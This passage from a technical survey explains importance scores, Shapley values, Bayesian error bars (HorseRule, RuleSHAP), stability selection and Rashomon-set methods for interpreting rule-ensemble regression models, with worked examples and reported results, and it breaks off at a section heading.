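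The worked model does not need regional curves, because $r_1$ already shows that the split belongs at $x_2$ = 0.5. Above it, the model is $10 + 6\,I(x_1 > 0.5) + 2r_2 - 3x_2$, and below it the first rule disappears. Neither version contains an interaction, so within each group the separate curves describe the model completely. In an ensemble with hundreds of rules, one input may share rules with a dozen others at slightly different thresholds, and no single rule shows which condition matters most. The splitting procedure picks out that condition but loses some accuracy, since one split stands in for many thresholds and the curves within a group will usually still differ a little.

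### An importance score from paths

The variance of an ALE curve over the training cases is an importance score that measures only the main effect. To capture interactions as well, Zhu and Apley keep the differences within each bin separate instead of averaging them. They take one difference from each bin, join these end to end into a path, and repeat until they have used all the differences. Their score is the variance of the path heights over both the input's values and the paths.

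When an input has no interactions, all the paths are identical and the score equals the variance of the input's own function. Otherwise the paths differ and the score is larger than the main effect, as Zhu and Apley prove. An input that never changes the predictions has only flat paths and scores zero, which RuleFit's formula doesn't guarantee.

Their list of desirable properties rules out refitting and extrapolation, and also requires that a score be quick to compute and need no model of how the inputs are distributed. They deliberately left out one attractive property, that the scores add up to the variance of the predictions. If two inputs have equal slopes and a strong negative correlation, their effects nearly cancel, so scores with this property would both be close to zero even though the prediction depends on each input.

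The differences within the bins determine how much a path rises or falls but not its starting height. Zhu and Apley therefore set all the paths to zero at one common value of the input, chosen to minimize the variance. For $x_1$ in the worked model, half of the paths jump by 6 and half are flat. The common zero has to lie on one side of the jump, which gives a variance of 6.75. Their code, however, takes the height within a bin to be halfway between the heights at its edges, which can change a score considerably for rule ensembles. In the worked model, the zero can then lie halfway up the jump, and the variance drops to 4.5, half the shuffling score of 9.0.

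The order in which the differences are joined also matters. The simplest method ranks the differences in each bin by size and joins those of the same rank. If the model's predictions are jagged, this turns random variation into apparent interactions, because one path collects all the smallest differences and another all the largest. The alternative, called connected paths, uses a tree to join differences from cases with similar values of the other inputs.

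Zhu and Apley compared the two on the 10,000-case simulation in which shuffling led a random forest to rank $x_3$ above $x_2$. The first row of the table follows from the target function. All scores are square roots, in the units of the output.

| Model and type of path | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ (unused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target function | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Neural network, connected | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.14 | 0.02 |
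| Boosted trees, connected | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.17 | 0.04 |
| Random forest, connected | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 0.04 |
| Boosted trees, by size | 1.79 | 1.64 | 1.32 | 0.14 |
| Random forest, by size | 2.17 | 2.14 | 1.77 | 0.21 |

Connected paths gave nearly the right scores for all three models, while joining by size inflated the forest's scores by about a third to a half. A rule ensemble's predictions jump at thresholds, as a tree's do, so connected paths are probably the safer choice for rule ensembles, although Zhu and Apley did not test any.

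The path scores were also more stable than the shuffling scores. In the experiment with 100 neural networks and two nearly equal inputs, they averaged 0.29 and 0.31, close to the true values. Relative to their size, they varied a quarter to a half as much between networks as the shuffling scores did. Even so, the most uneven pair of path scores from a single network was 0.20 and 0.38, so staying near the data doesn't remove the uncertainty from a small sample.

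For a real example, they fitted a neural network to 17,333 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington. The working-day indicator had a main-effect score of only 0.09, fifth among ten inputs, but a total score of 0.56, second only to the hour of the day. The gap between the scores suggested an interaction, and an ALE surface showed that the model predicted rush-hour peaks only on working days. The average squared Shapley value ranked the same input fourth.

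The path scores took at most about three seconds per input in these two examples. Shuffling 50 times took between ten seconds and a minute, and Shapley values took between 12 and 40 minutes. All three methods treat the fitted model as a fixed formula. Zhu and Apley say they don't consider the uncertainty from training it, so a score with no error bar could still change if the analyst collected new data and refitted the model.

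## Error bars and Shapley values for rule models, 2018 to 2026

An error bar on an importance score shows how much the score might change if the analyst collected a new sample and refitted the ensemble. HorseRule and RuleSHAP, two later methods that keep RuleFit's rules but replace its lasso, add the error bars that RuleFit lacks. RuleSHAP also replaces the importance score, because no error bar on RuleFit's score can show that an input has no effect.

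### Why one lasso fit has no error bar

In ordinary linear regression, the analyst picks the terms before seeing the outputs, and a standard formula gives the margin of error of each coefficient. RuleFit uses the outputs twice to pick its terms, first to grow the trees and then to choose among their rules. The surviving rules fit the sample well partly by luck, so the standard formula would understate the margins of error of their coefficients. The lasso penalty also pulls every coefficient towards zero, so an interval around the fitted value would have the wrong centre.

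In *Computing SHAP values for rule ensembles*, a guide to the `pre` package, Fokkema fits an ensemble to 111 daily ozone readings. The package prints an estimated prediction error of 352 with a standard error of 99, but it prints no standard errors for the twelve rule coefficients. Eight of the rules have nearly the same conditions, with wind speed above a cutoff between 5.7 and 7.4 and temperature at or below a cutoff between 82 and 87. Their coefficients range from −0.05 to −10.97. With another sample, the lasso could easily have divided the same total among them differently.

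### HorseRule

Nalenz and Villani's HorseRule method, described in *Tree Ensembles with Rule Structured Horseshoe Regularization* (2017; journal version 2018), replaced the lasso with a Bayesian regression. The regression starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which coefficients are plausible before anyone looks at the data, and updates it with the data to give the posterior. A simulation draws thousands of complete sets of coefficients from the posterior. The analyst can compute any score for each set and use the spread of the scores as the error bar. The middle 95% of the scores form a 95% credible interval.

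HorseRule uses the horseshoe prior, under which each coefficient follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\lambda_k\tau\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ is the noise standard deviation, $\tau$ is a factor shared by all terms, and $\lambda_k$ is specific to term $k$. A small $\tau$ pushes most coefficients close to zero, while a large $\lambda_k$ allows an important one to stay large. The lasso applies the same penalty to every term, so it shrinks the important coefficients too.

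Nalenz and Villani made the prior stricter for long rules and for rules that fire for almost all or almost none of the cases. The typical size of $\lambda_k$ for a rule with support $s_k$ and $m_k$ conditions is

$$A_k = \frac{\big(2\min(s_k,\,1-s_k)\big)^{\mu}}{m_k^{\,\eta}}$$

with default values of $\mu = 1$ and $\eta = 2$. A rule with one condition and a support of 0.5 gets $A_k = 1$, and so does every linear term. In the worked model, $r_2$ gets 0.4 and $r_1$, which has two conditions, gets 0.125. The Boston rule that fires for only five neighbourhoods would get 0.002. The prior is still flexible, because $\lambda_k$ has about a 6% chance of being more than ten times $A_k$. A rare or complicated rule can therefore stay in the model if the evidence for it is strong.

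Across 16 datasets, HorseRule with a tuned prior ranked 3.0 on average for prediction error among seven methods, and RuleFit ranked 4.9. For the Boston housing data, Nalenz and Villani computed RuleFit's importance scores for every posterior draw, scaled so that the highest was 1. The percentage of lower-status residents had a median score of 1 with hardly any spread, and the number of rooms had a median of about 0.75. The score for nitric oxide varied widely between draws, while the score for the share of old houses was low in nearly all of them.

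These intervals show how uncertain the scores are, but they don't correct the scores' earlier faults, such as ranking rules highly when their effects nearly cancel. The two most important rules in the Boston model had coefficients of 24.1 and −21.9 and gave different outputs for only six neighbourhoods, all very close to the employment centres. Wherever both rules fire, together they add 2.2 to the prediction. The lasso would be unlikely to keep such a pair, because the pair adds 46 to the sum of absolute coefficients, but the horseshoe prior barely shrinks large coefficients.

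The intervals are also probably too narrow, because HorseRule uses the same data to find the rules and to estimate their weights. Nalenz and Villani acknowledge this and tried using half the data for each step. This raised prediction error by 54% on a dataset of 308 diamonds and 25% on the 506 Boston neighbourhoods, but only 1% on 4,177 abalones. They suggest splitting the data when the sample is reasonably large and the uncertainty matters.

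### A score that cannot go below zero

Researchers usually test whether an input matters by checking whether an interval contains zero. This works for a coefficient because the draws for a useless term fall on both sides of zero. But RuleFit's importance scores are sums of absolute values, so they cannot be negative, which Spadaccini and colleagues call a boundary problem.

Suppose the draws for the coefficient of a useless term follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from −0.20 to 0.20, which correctly allows for no effect. The interval for its absolute value runs from 0.003 to 0.22, which excludes zero. The problem gets worse when absolute values are summed over several terms. For 50 independent terms of this kind, the sum is about 4.0, with an interval from 3.2 to 4.8, although the signed sum averages zero.

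The interval for a score could reach zero only if all the relevant coefficients were exactly zero in enough of the draws. This never happens, because the simulation draws them from a continuous distribution. But when Nalenz and Villani fitted HorseRule to 102 prostate tissue samples with measurements of 5,966 genes, they reported that the intervals for the ten most important rules all contained zero. They must have counted tiny values as zero, so the result depends on the cutoff they used.

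Testing requires a measure that can be positive or negative. van de Wiel, Amestoy and Hoogland (2023), in *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models*, used Shapley values for this purpose in a Bayesian regression without rules. Their model has a term for each input and one for the product of almost every pair. An input's Shapley value is its own term plus half of each product that contains it, after centring. They added four noise inputs, fitted the model to 1,000 people, and computed intervals for the Shapley values of 100 others. For the noise input they plotted, all 100 intervals contained zero, while most of the intervals for age did not. The model limits interactions to products, a form the analyst must assume in advance. RuleSHAP extends the approach to rules, which don't require that assumption.

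### Shapley values in the worked model

Shapley values come from a method the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. For a prediction, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. One reveals the inputs of a case one at a time, in some order, and records how much each input changes the expected prediction. An input's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders.

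For a case with $x_1$ = 0.8, $x_2$ = 0.6 and $x_3$ = 0.9, the expected prediction is 10.4 before any of these values is known. Revealing $x_1$ before $x_2$ raises the chance that $r_1$ fires from 1/4 to 1/2, which raises the expected prediction by 1.5. Revealing $x_1$ after $x_2$ raises that chance from 1/2 to 1, which raises the expected prediction by 3. Both orders are equally common and the position of $x_3$ makes no difference, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of the two increases, 2.25.

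If $x_2$ were 0.3 instead, $x_1$ would still add 1.5 when it came first, but nothing when it came second, because the rule could no longer fire. Its value would be 0.75. The values for a low $x_1$ are the same with a minus sign:

| Shapley value of $x_1$ | $x_2$ above 0.5 | $x_2$ at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ above 0.5 | +2.25 | +0.75 |
| $x_1$ at most 0.5 | −2.25 | −0.75 |

The values for all the inputs add up to the centred prediction:

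| Case | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6, 0.9) | +2.25 | +1.95 | +1.60 | +5.80 | 16.2 |
| (0.3, 0.9, 0.5) | −2.25 | −0.45 | −0.40 | −3.10 | 7.3 |

In the second case, $r_1$ doesn't fire, and RuleFit's local score for the rule gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ 0.75 each. The rule's Shapley values are −2.25 for $x_1$, which fails its condition, and +0.75 for $x_2$, which meets its condition. The linear term lowers the total for $x_2$ to −0.45.

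A common overall score is the average absolute Shapley value, which is 1.5 for $x_1$, 0.94 for $x_2$ and 0.64 for $x_3$. This ranking agrees with shuffling but not with RuleFit's importance score, which puts $x_2$ first, because the effects of $x_2$ through the linear term and the rule partly cancel within each case before the absolute value is taken. Shapley values also distinguish between unequal conditions in a rule. In the model $F$ from the section on importance scores, $x_2$ gets a value of at most 0.001 for the 99.9% of cases that meet its condition, whereas RuleFit gave it half of the rule's score.

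### A weighted average of partial dependence functions

The expected prediction when some inputs are known is the partial dependence on those inputs. Spadaccini and colleagues therefore describe Shapley values as a weighted average of partial dependence functions. With $p$ inputs,

$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S} \frac{1}{p\binom{p-1}{|S|}}\Big(F_{S\cup j}(x) - F_S(x)\Big)$$

where $S$ runs over every set of inputs that excludes $x_j$, $|S|$ is the number of inputs in the set, and $F_S(x)$ is the partial dependence on the set at the case's own values. For the empty set, it is the mean prediction. The weights give each set size the same total influence.

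If an input has no interactions, all the differences are equal, and its Shapley value is the height of its centred partial dependence curve. The Shapley value of $x_3$ is therefore +1.6 when $x_3$ is above 0.8 and −0.4 when it is below. If an input does interact with others, cases with the same value of that input can have different Shapley values, as the four values for $x_1$ show.

Shapley values share partial dependence's weakness when inputs are correlated, because they use predictions for the same unlikely combinations of inputs. The two ensembles described earlier fit the training data identically but disagree where both inputs are above 0.8, a corner with no data. For a case with only $x_1$ above 0.8, both predict 16, which is 3.8 above their average. The first ensemble gives Shapley values of +4.8 for $x_1$ and −1.0 for $x_2$, and the second gives +3.7 and +0.1. The training data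 can't determine whether the low $x_2$ lowered or raised the prediction.

### The exact formula for one rule

In an additive model, an input's Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values across the terms, so each term can be handled separately. For a linear term, the value is the slope times the difference between the input and its average. Rules are harder because a direct calculation has to consider every subset of the inputs. RuleSHAP's main mathematical contribution is a formula that avoids this.

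To compute the values for a case $x$, take a training case $t$ and replace its inputs with those of $x$, one by one in random order. An input gets credit if the rule switches on or off at the moment of its replacement. Let $R_j$ be 1 if a case meets the rule's condition on $x_j$ and 0 otherwise. Among the conditions on the other inputs, let $u$ be the number that $t$ meets and $x$ fails, and let $w$ be the number that $x$ meets and $t$ fails. For a rule with the coefficient $a$ and $n$ training cases,

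$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{a}{n}\sum_{t}\big(R_j(x)-R_j(t)\big)\,\frac{u!\,w!}{(u+w+1)!}$$

The sum includes a training case $t$ only if each condition holds for $x$, $t$ or both. If both fail the same condition, the rule can't fire at any stage, so no input gets credit. If $x$ and $t$ agree on the condition for $x_j$, replacing $x_j$ changes nothing and the first factor is zero.

The fraction is the share of orders in which replacing $x_j$ switches the rule. This happens only if the $w$ inputs that fail in $t$ have already changed and the $u$ inputs that fail in $x$ have not. Spadaccini and colleagues write the same fraction with a binomial coefficient.

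For $r_1$ and the case with $x_1$ = 0.8 and $x_2$ = 0.6, half of the training cases also have a high $x_1$ and contribute nothing. A quarter have a low $x_1$ and a high $x_2$, so $u$ and $w$ are both zero and the fraction is 1. The remaining quarter fail both conditions, so $w$ is 1 and the fraction is 1/2. The Shapley value is 6 × (0.25 + 0.125) = 2.25, as before.

The calculation is exact in the sense that it considers every order of the inputs and every training case, not a random sample. It is also fast. A rule with three inputs has only eight patterns of met and failed conditions, so counting the training cases with each pattern is enough to find the values for every case. TreeSHAP, the usual method for trees, first has to turn a rule with $D$ inputs into a tree, and takes $D + 1$ times as long.

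The formula doesn't need a Bayesian model, and in 2026 Fokkema's `pre` package began to offer it for ordinary lasso ensembles. On the first day in the ozone data, the Shapley values were −10.83 for temperature, +1.84 for sunshine, +0.10 for wind, −0.67 for the day of the month, and zero for the month, because no rule contains it. They add up to −9.56, so the model predicted that much less ozone than average.

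The package can also separate an input's main effect from its interactions. On that day, wind had a main effect of +1.43, but its interaction with temperature (−1.78) and its much smaller interactions with other inputs almost cancelled this. In the worked model, the value of 2.25 for $x_1$ is the sum of a main effect of 1.5 and an interaction of 0.75 with $x_2$. Shapley values still split the interaction equally between the two inputs, whereas RuleFit splits the whole rule.

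According to Spadaccini's help page for the function, *shap*, the averages use the training data unless the user supplies other reference data. The choice of reference data can change the Shapley values. In the worked model, the value of $x_1$ in the first case would be 3 instead of 2.25 if all the reference cases had a high $x_2$. The values in `pre` have no error bars because they come from a single lasso fit.

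### How RuleSHAP fits its model

RuleSHAP gets its error bars by computing Shapley values for every posterior draw of the coefficients. Shapley values are signed, so the interval for a useless input can contain zero. An input's interval can also stay narrow when two of its rules are near-duplicates. One rule may have the larger coefficient in some draws and the other in the rest, which makes the intervals for both coefficients wide, but the sum of the coefficients can stay nearly constant.

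The intervals are only as good as the model underneath, and Spadaccini and colleagues changed both the rules and the regression. They fit a RuleSHAP model in five steps:

1. Fit a Bayesian regression with linear terms only, and keep what it leaves unexplained.
2. Grow a random forest to predict this remainder. Record each case's out-of-bag prediction, which comes only from trees that didn't train on the case, and estimate the size of the errors.
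3. Grow a second forest on artificial outcomes. For each tree, draw a new set of outcomes from normal distributions centred on the out-of-bag predictions.
4. Combine the conditions on each path in every possible way to form the rules.
5. Fit all the rules and linear terms together, using a horseshoe prior with separate shrinkage for the two groups.

After step 1, the rules only need to describe what straight lines can't. Step 3 addresses the double use of the data. Each tree in an ordinary forest is grown on about 63% of the cases, so its rules already fit most of the outcomes that the regression uses to test them. Artificial outcomes contain different noise, which makes it harder for a rule to do well by fitting the noise in the real ones. In one simulated dataset, rules from an ordinary forest produced significant effects for an irrelevant input over part of its range, but rules from the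 modified forest didn't.

Step 4 makes a simple rule available whenever it could replace a longer one. RuleSHAP allows at most three inputs per rule and, like HorseRule, shrinks longer rules more strongly.

Step 5 protects the linear terms. In HorseRule, a single shrinkage factor $\tau$ applies to every term. A model may contain thousands of useless rules, which push $\tau$ towards zero, so a linear term needs an unusually large factor of its own to avoid being shrunk away. RuleSHAP gives rule coefficients a prior standard deviation of $\lambda_k\tau_R\tau\sigma$ and linear coefficients one of $\gamma_j\tau_L\tau\sigma$, so useless rules can lower $\tau_R$ without affecting $\tau_L$.

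Once the second forest has grown the rules, they stay the same in every posterior draw. The method's intervals therefore mainly reflect uncertainty about the rules' weights, and some uncertainty about the rules themselves remains.

### Tests on simulated data

Nalenz and Villani had already tested how well HorseRule recovers linear effects. They simulated data with 100 inputs, of which five had slopes of 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 and the other 95 had no effect on the output. With 500 cases, the errors in the five slopes added up to 1.42 for RuleFit and 0.37 for HorseRule. But random noise made up less than 3% of the variation in the output, which is far less than in most health data.

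Spadaccini and colleagues used a harder problem in which noise made up about 80%:

$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 + \text{noise}$$

The simulation had five or 25 useless inputs in addition to the relevant ones, a correlation of 0.3 among all inputs, and between 100 and 5,000 cases. RuleFit dropped both linear terms, $x_4$ and $x_5$. HorseRule was not much better, but RuleSHAP usually kept both.

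They also compared each model's Shapley values with the true effects. In small samples, RuleSHAP was the best at finding the linear effects and at finding no effect for the useless inputs, but it missed the effect of $x_3$. A straight line can't capture that effect, which is a symmetrical U shape, and there was too little data for RuleSHAP's conservative procedure to produce useful rules. HorseRule and the random forest found it, but they also found effects for the useless inputs. With more data, RuleSHAP matched or beat the others on every input. The test problem favors RuleSHAP, since two of the five relevant inputs have exactly the linear effects that it is designed to preserve.

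The comparison of error bars included BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which draws collections of trees from a posterior. The researchers simulated 100 datasets at each of three sample sizes (500, 1,000 and 3,000) and counted how often a 95% interval for a Shapley value excluded zero. RuleSHAP's intervals excluded zero least often for useless inputs and most often for relevant ones. BART was the worst at telling the two apart, and HorseRule was in between. Spadaccini and colleagues still call for a thorough study of coverage, meaning how often the intervals contain the true value. Each interval also applies to only one input and one case, so a plot with thousands of intervals may contain some false findings even if each interval has the correct coverage.

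Two common alternatives performed very poorly in a separate simulation, repeated 100 times, with 1,000 cases, five relevant inputs and 25 irrelevant ones. One was a published method for computing confidence intervals for a random forest's importance scores. The other used XGBoost to select the eight inputs with the largest average absolute Shapley values, then tested those inputs with a linear regression on the same data.

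| Method | Tests of useless inputs | False positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest intervals | 2,500 | 2,438 | 97.5% |
| XGBoost, then linear regression | 309 | 68 | 22.0% |

Both rates should have been 5%. The second method fails because the useless inputs that pass the first step are the ones that happen to fit the sample, which is also why a lasso fit has no simple error bar. For the random forest, Spadaccini and colleagues point to possible bias in the out-of-bag error estimates. They ran only one setup, so the rates may differ for other data.

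### Blood pressure and cholesterol in Amsterdam

Spadaccini and colleagues predicted systolic blood pressure and cholesterol using data on 21,570 participants in HELIUS, a study of health among ethnic groups in Amsterdam. These were the same people as in van de Wiel and colleagues' study. The inputs included age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index (BMI), blood glucose, smoking and coffee drinking. The researchers added four noise inputs as a control. The final models used data on 10,000 people. All four noise inputs had Shapley values close to zero, and their intervals contained zero.

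For blood pressure, RuleSHAP relied mostly on linear terms and predicted about as well as an ordinary linear regression. For cholesterol, it predicted better than the linear regression and found an interaction between age and sex. Women had notably higher predicted cholesterol than men only at older ages, and the gap was largest above 52, soon after the average age of menopause in Western countries. A linear regression on the same people, which used one coefficient for sex at all ages, estimated the difference at 0.004 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero.

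The model also linked heavier smoking to lower blood pressure, and the interval excluded zero. The linear regression gave the same result. Blood pressure fell by 0.048 standard deviations for each standard deviation of smoking, about a sixth the size of the effect of age. Other studies have found the same pattern, and one suggested that the cause is a systematic error in measuring smokers' blood pressure. A credible interval can't reveal such an error, because the error would be present in every sample.

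The cholesterol result was similarly puzzling, since people with higher glucose had lower predicted cholesterol. This may be because the analysis didn't account for diabetes diagnoses or treatment. Spadaccini and colleagues also warn that people with diabetes may have been less likely to take part in the study, which could have created some of the interactions.

### Running time

A RuleSHAP model has about 10,000 terms, almost all of them rules, and the simulation draws all their coefficients together thousands of times. Below about 10,000 cases, the running time grows with the square of the sample size. On a computing cluster, one model took about 40 minutes for 300 cases, six hours for 1,000 and almost five days for 5,000. At that rate, 10,000 cases would take nearly three weeks. Spadaccini and colleagues made 20,000 draws per model so that they wouldn't have to check each simulation by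 hand, and they expect that fewer would be enough in most practical work. Running several shorter simulations in parallel would also save time. The running time depends mainly on how many rules the forest produces and hardly at all on the number of inputs.

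## From one fitted model to claims about the data, 2010 to 2026

RuleSHAP's intervals mainly show how uncertain the weights are for a given list of rules, but a new sample would usually produce a different list. Another model fitted to the same sample may predict just as well but give different importance scores and curves. Even a model that came out the same every time would only describe how inputs and outputs vary together, and researchers often want to know more.

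### How the lasso chooses between near-duplicates

Suppose that house prices, in thousands of dollars, jump by 2 in neighbourhoods with more than 6.62 rooms per house, and that the trees supply two candidate rules, "more than 6.62 rooms" and "more than 6.64 rooms". The rules differ only for neighbourhoods between the two thresholds. If there are three of these and either rule would get a coefficient of 2, the penalty is the same for both, so the lasso's choice depends only on those three prices. It selects the wrong rule when noise lowers their average by more than 1. If the noise in each price is normal with a standard deviation of 4, this happens in about a third of samples.

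The mistake barely changes the predictions, but it would mislead a reader who took 6.62 rooms to be a finding.

Mistaking one input for another is more serious, and correlated inputs make it likely. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (Nouraie, Smith and Muller, 2025) describes a theorem that Faletto and Bien proved in 2022 about a linear model with two highly correlated, equally relevant inputs and a third that matters less. When the lasso is run on many random subsamples, as the data grow it picks each of the two important inputs about half of the time and the less important one nearly always. Judging the inputs by how often the lasso picked them would therefore rank the least important one first. If an irrelevant input is highly correlated with relevant ones, the lasso may fail to tell them apart however much data there are.

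These results are about ordinary inputs. The problem is probably worse for rule ensembles, because hundreds of trees grown on similar data produce many nearly identical candidate rules. The trees also change with the sample, so the lasso selects from different candidates each time.

### Keeping the rules that recur

Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, uses this variation to filter the terms. The analyst runs the lasso on many random halves of the data, records how often it picks each term, and keeps the terms whose frequency exceeds a threshold $\pi$. If the lasso picks $q$ of the $p$ candidates on average, the expected number of useless terms that get through is at most

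$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

With 2,000 candidate rules, 40 selected from each half of the data and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is one useless rule. The guarantee assumes that every useless term has the same chance of selection, which is doubtful because a near-copy of a real rule is much more likely to be selected than a rule about an irrelevant input.

Stability selection also fails when similar terms split the selections between them, a problem known as vote splitting. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) gives the example of two genes in a breast cancer dataset whose activity has a correlation of 0.974. Roughly half of the subsamples may pick one gene and half the other, so neither passes a high threshold, although both predict the outcome well. In a simulated dataset, with a threshold of 0.8, stability selection kept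 no inputs and had a squared prediction error of 17.38. A variant that counts votes for groups of similar inputs kept eight and had an error of 9.20. The method proposed in the paper kept twelve and had an error of 0.32. Zhang, Bien and Taeb used the simulated dataset to illustrate vote splitting, so the differences are probably larger than usual.

Their method measures how well the inputs of two models can stand in for each other, instead of only checking whether the models share an input. For two single terms, the measure is their squared correlation. If two rules each fire for 100 of 500 cases and have 95 of those cases in common, their correlation is 0.94 and their similarity is 0.88, while a count of shared rules gives zero. The method then returns several interchangeable models instead of one. For a rule ensemble, these would be several short lists of rules, and a reader could see which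 rules replace each other.

One can also change the lasso's inputs or its penalties. Nouraie, Smith and Muller rank the inputs by how well they predict the output, then replace each one with the part of it that higher-ranked inputs can't predict, so the lasso no longer has to choose between correlated terms. Applied to rules, this would turn "more than 6.64 rooms" into whatever is left of that rule after accounting for "more than 6.62 rooms", which is no longer a readable condition. In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) keep the inputs unchanged and multiply each one's penalty by $1 - 1/\text{rank}$. The input ranked first has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty, and the tenth has 90% of it. With either method, if the initial ranking puts the wrong one of two correlated inputs first, the lasso will select the wrong one more consistently than before.

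SIRUS, which Clément Bénard and his co-authors published in 2021, applies stability selection to rules. It grows a random forest of shallow trees, counts how often each rule appears across the trees, and keeps the most frequent rules. Splits can only occur at a few quantiles of each input, such as its deciles, so near-duplicates like "more than 6.62" and "more than 6.64" count as the same rule. When two inputs are correlated, the count can still be divided between rules that use one and rules that use the other.

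SIRUS chooses rules by frequency, regardless of how well they fit the data as a set. *MOSS* (Liu, 2025) searches the rules of a random forest for the set of at most $k$ rules that best fits the training data, subject to their frequencies in the forest adding up to at least $\epsilon$. Lowering $\epsilon$ step by step gives a series of rule sets that trade stability for accuracy. Sets slightly below the maximum stability can often fit much better.

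Liu compared the methods on data about a galaxy, using five different splits into training and test cases:

| Method | Rules that appeared in all five splits | Average $R^2$ on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 2 | 0.74 |
| RuleFit | 0 | 0.85 |
| MOSS | 4 | 0.83 |

SIRUS and RuleFit each had nine rules, and none of RuleFit's appeared every time. A larger comparison covered about 30 regression datasets, with 15 rules per method. Liu measured stability as twice the number of rules shared by two lists from different training sets, divided by the total length of the lists. Two lists of 15 rules with five in common score 0.33. SIRUS was the most stable method but nearly the least accurate. The most stable version of MOSS matched its stability, within one standard error, on 24 of 31 datasets, and its $R^2$ on those datasets was about 10% higher. It was nearly three times as stable as FIRE, an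 accurate but unstable method, and its $R^2$ was 2% lower. RuleFit had the worst average rank for accuracy.

RuleFit was at a disadvantage in this test because it normally keeps many more than 15 rules. The overlap measure also counts two rules with slightly different thresholds as different, although Liu reports that other measures led to the same conclusions. The stability scores are probably too high for every method because they come from tenfold cross-validation, in which any two training sets share eight ninths of their cases, while separate samples would share none.

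A partial dependence curve is often more stable than the list of rules behind it. If one sample yields the rule "more than 6.62 rooms" and another yields "more than 6.64 rooms", the lists have no rule in common but the curves are almost identical. The curves do change when the lasso switches between inputs, because part of the effect moves from one input's curve to the other's.

### Other models that fit as well

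Different models can be almost equally accurate on the same sample. In 2001 Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. An importance score describes only one of these models, and another may rank the variables differently.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed model class reliance as a remedy in 2019. They define a model's reliance on an input as its error after that input is shuffled divided by its error before. They then report the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a good reference model's.

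The range can be worked out by hand for a small example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let the output be $x_2$ plus noise with a variance of 1. The best linear model uses only $x_2$ and has a squared error of 1. The model $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ has an error of 1.05, so it is within a tolerance of 5%. Shuffling $x_1$ raises its error to 1.5, which gives a reliance of 1.43. These are the ranges over all linear models within the tolerance:

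| Tolerance | Reliance on $x_1$ | Reliance on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.98 to 1.43 | 1.52 to 5.14 |
| 10% | 0.96 to 1.82 | 1.19 to 6.08 |

A ratio below 1 means that shuffling slightly improves the predictions. With a tolerance of 5%, the ranges don't overlap, so every good linear model relies more on $x_2$ than on $x_1$. No single model could support this claim about the data. With a tolerance of 10%, the ranges overlap and the claim fails, so it depends on the tolerance the analyst chose.

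The calculation also works for a rule ensemble with a fixed list of rules, because the model is then linear in its weights. The resulting range would be too narrow, though, since it leaves out every model with other rules. When inputs are correlated, the range also depends on predictions for cases unlike the real ones, because shuffling creates such cases. Two of the models in the table may agree closely on every plausible case and still have very different reliances.

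The Rashomon importance distribution, which Jon Donnelly and his co-authors introduced in 2023, also accounts for how importance might change with a new sample. They draw many samples with replacement from the data. For each sample, they find all the small decision trees that are nearly as accurate as the best one and compute each input's importance in every tree. They average the results over the samples to get a distribution of importance for each input. An input that is important in only a few good trees, or only in some samples, gets a spread-out distribution instead of a single misleading score.

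MOSS can be seen as a way to search such a set with less computation. On one dataset, Liu built a series of 20-rule sets from 1,000 candidates, and nine of them had similar training errors but clearly different stability. An analyst could therefore choose the most stable of several sets with similar errors, using little computation. Listing all the good models is much harder. According to Liu, existing methods that enumerate near-optimal rule models handle only yes/no outcomes and need a great deal of computation.

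### Curves as estimates

If many samples and models are possible, a partial dependence curve is an estimate, and one can ask how far it is likely to be from the true curve. Molnar, Freiesleben and their co-authors worked this out in a paper first posted in 2021. They define the true curve as the partial dependence of the target function, and split the average squared error of the fitted curve at a value $v$ into three parts:

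$$E\big[(\hat F_j(v) - F^*_j(v))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(E[\hat F_j(v)] - F^*_j(v)\big)^2}_{\text{model bias}} + \underbrace{\text{variance from fitting}}_{\text{new training sample}} + \underbrace{\text{variance from averaging}}_{\text{finite number of cases}}$$

Suppose the worked model is the target function and an analyst fits a rule ensemble to data from it. The true curve for $x_1$ has a step of 3. If the lasso penalty shrinks the coefficient of $r_1$ from 6 to 5 on average, the step averages 2.5, and the difference is model bias. The coefficient also varies from sample to sample. The height of the step also depends on the share of cases with $x_2$ above 0.5. With 100 cases, this share has a standard deviation of 0.05, and a shift of one standard deviation would change a step of 3 by about 0.3.

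Averaging over more cases reduces only the last part. To estimate the variance from fitting, Molnar's group refits the model on many resampled datasets, averages the curves, and draws a confidence band from their spread. Because the resampled datasets overlap, the refitted curves look more alike than curves from new samples would, so the group widens the band with a correction. With ten refits, each on two thirds of the data, the correction makes the band about 2.4 times as wide. The group treats permutation importance the same way.

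Each refit of a rule ensemble grows new trees and runs the lasso again, so the band reflects changes in both the rules and their weights. But more refits won't reveal the model bias. If the lasso always shrinks the step to about 2.5, the band will be centred there, and with enough data it may exclude the true value of 3.

### When a curve shows cause and effect

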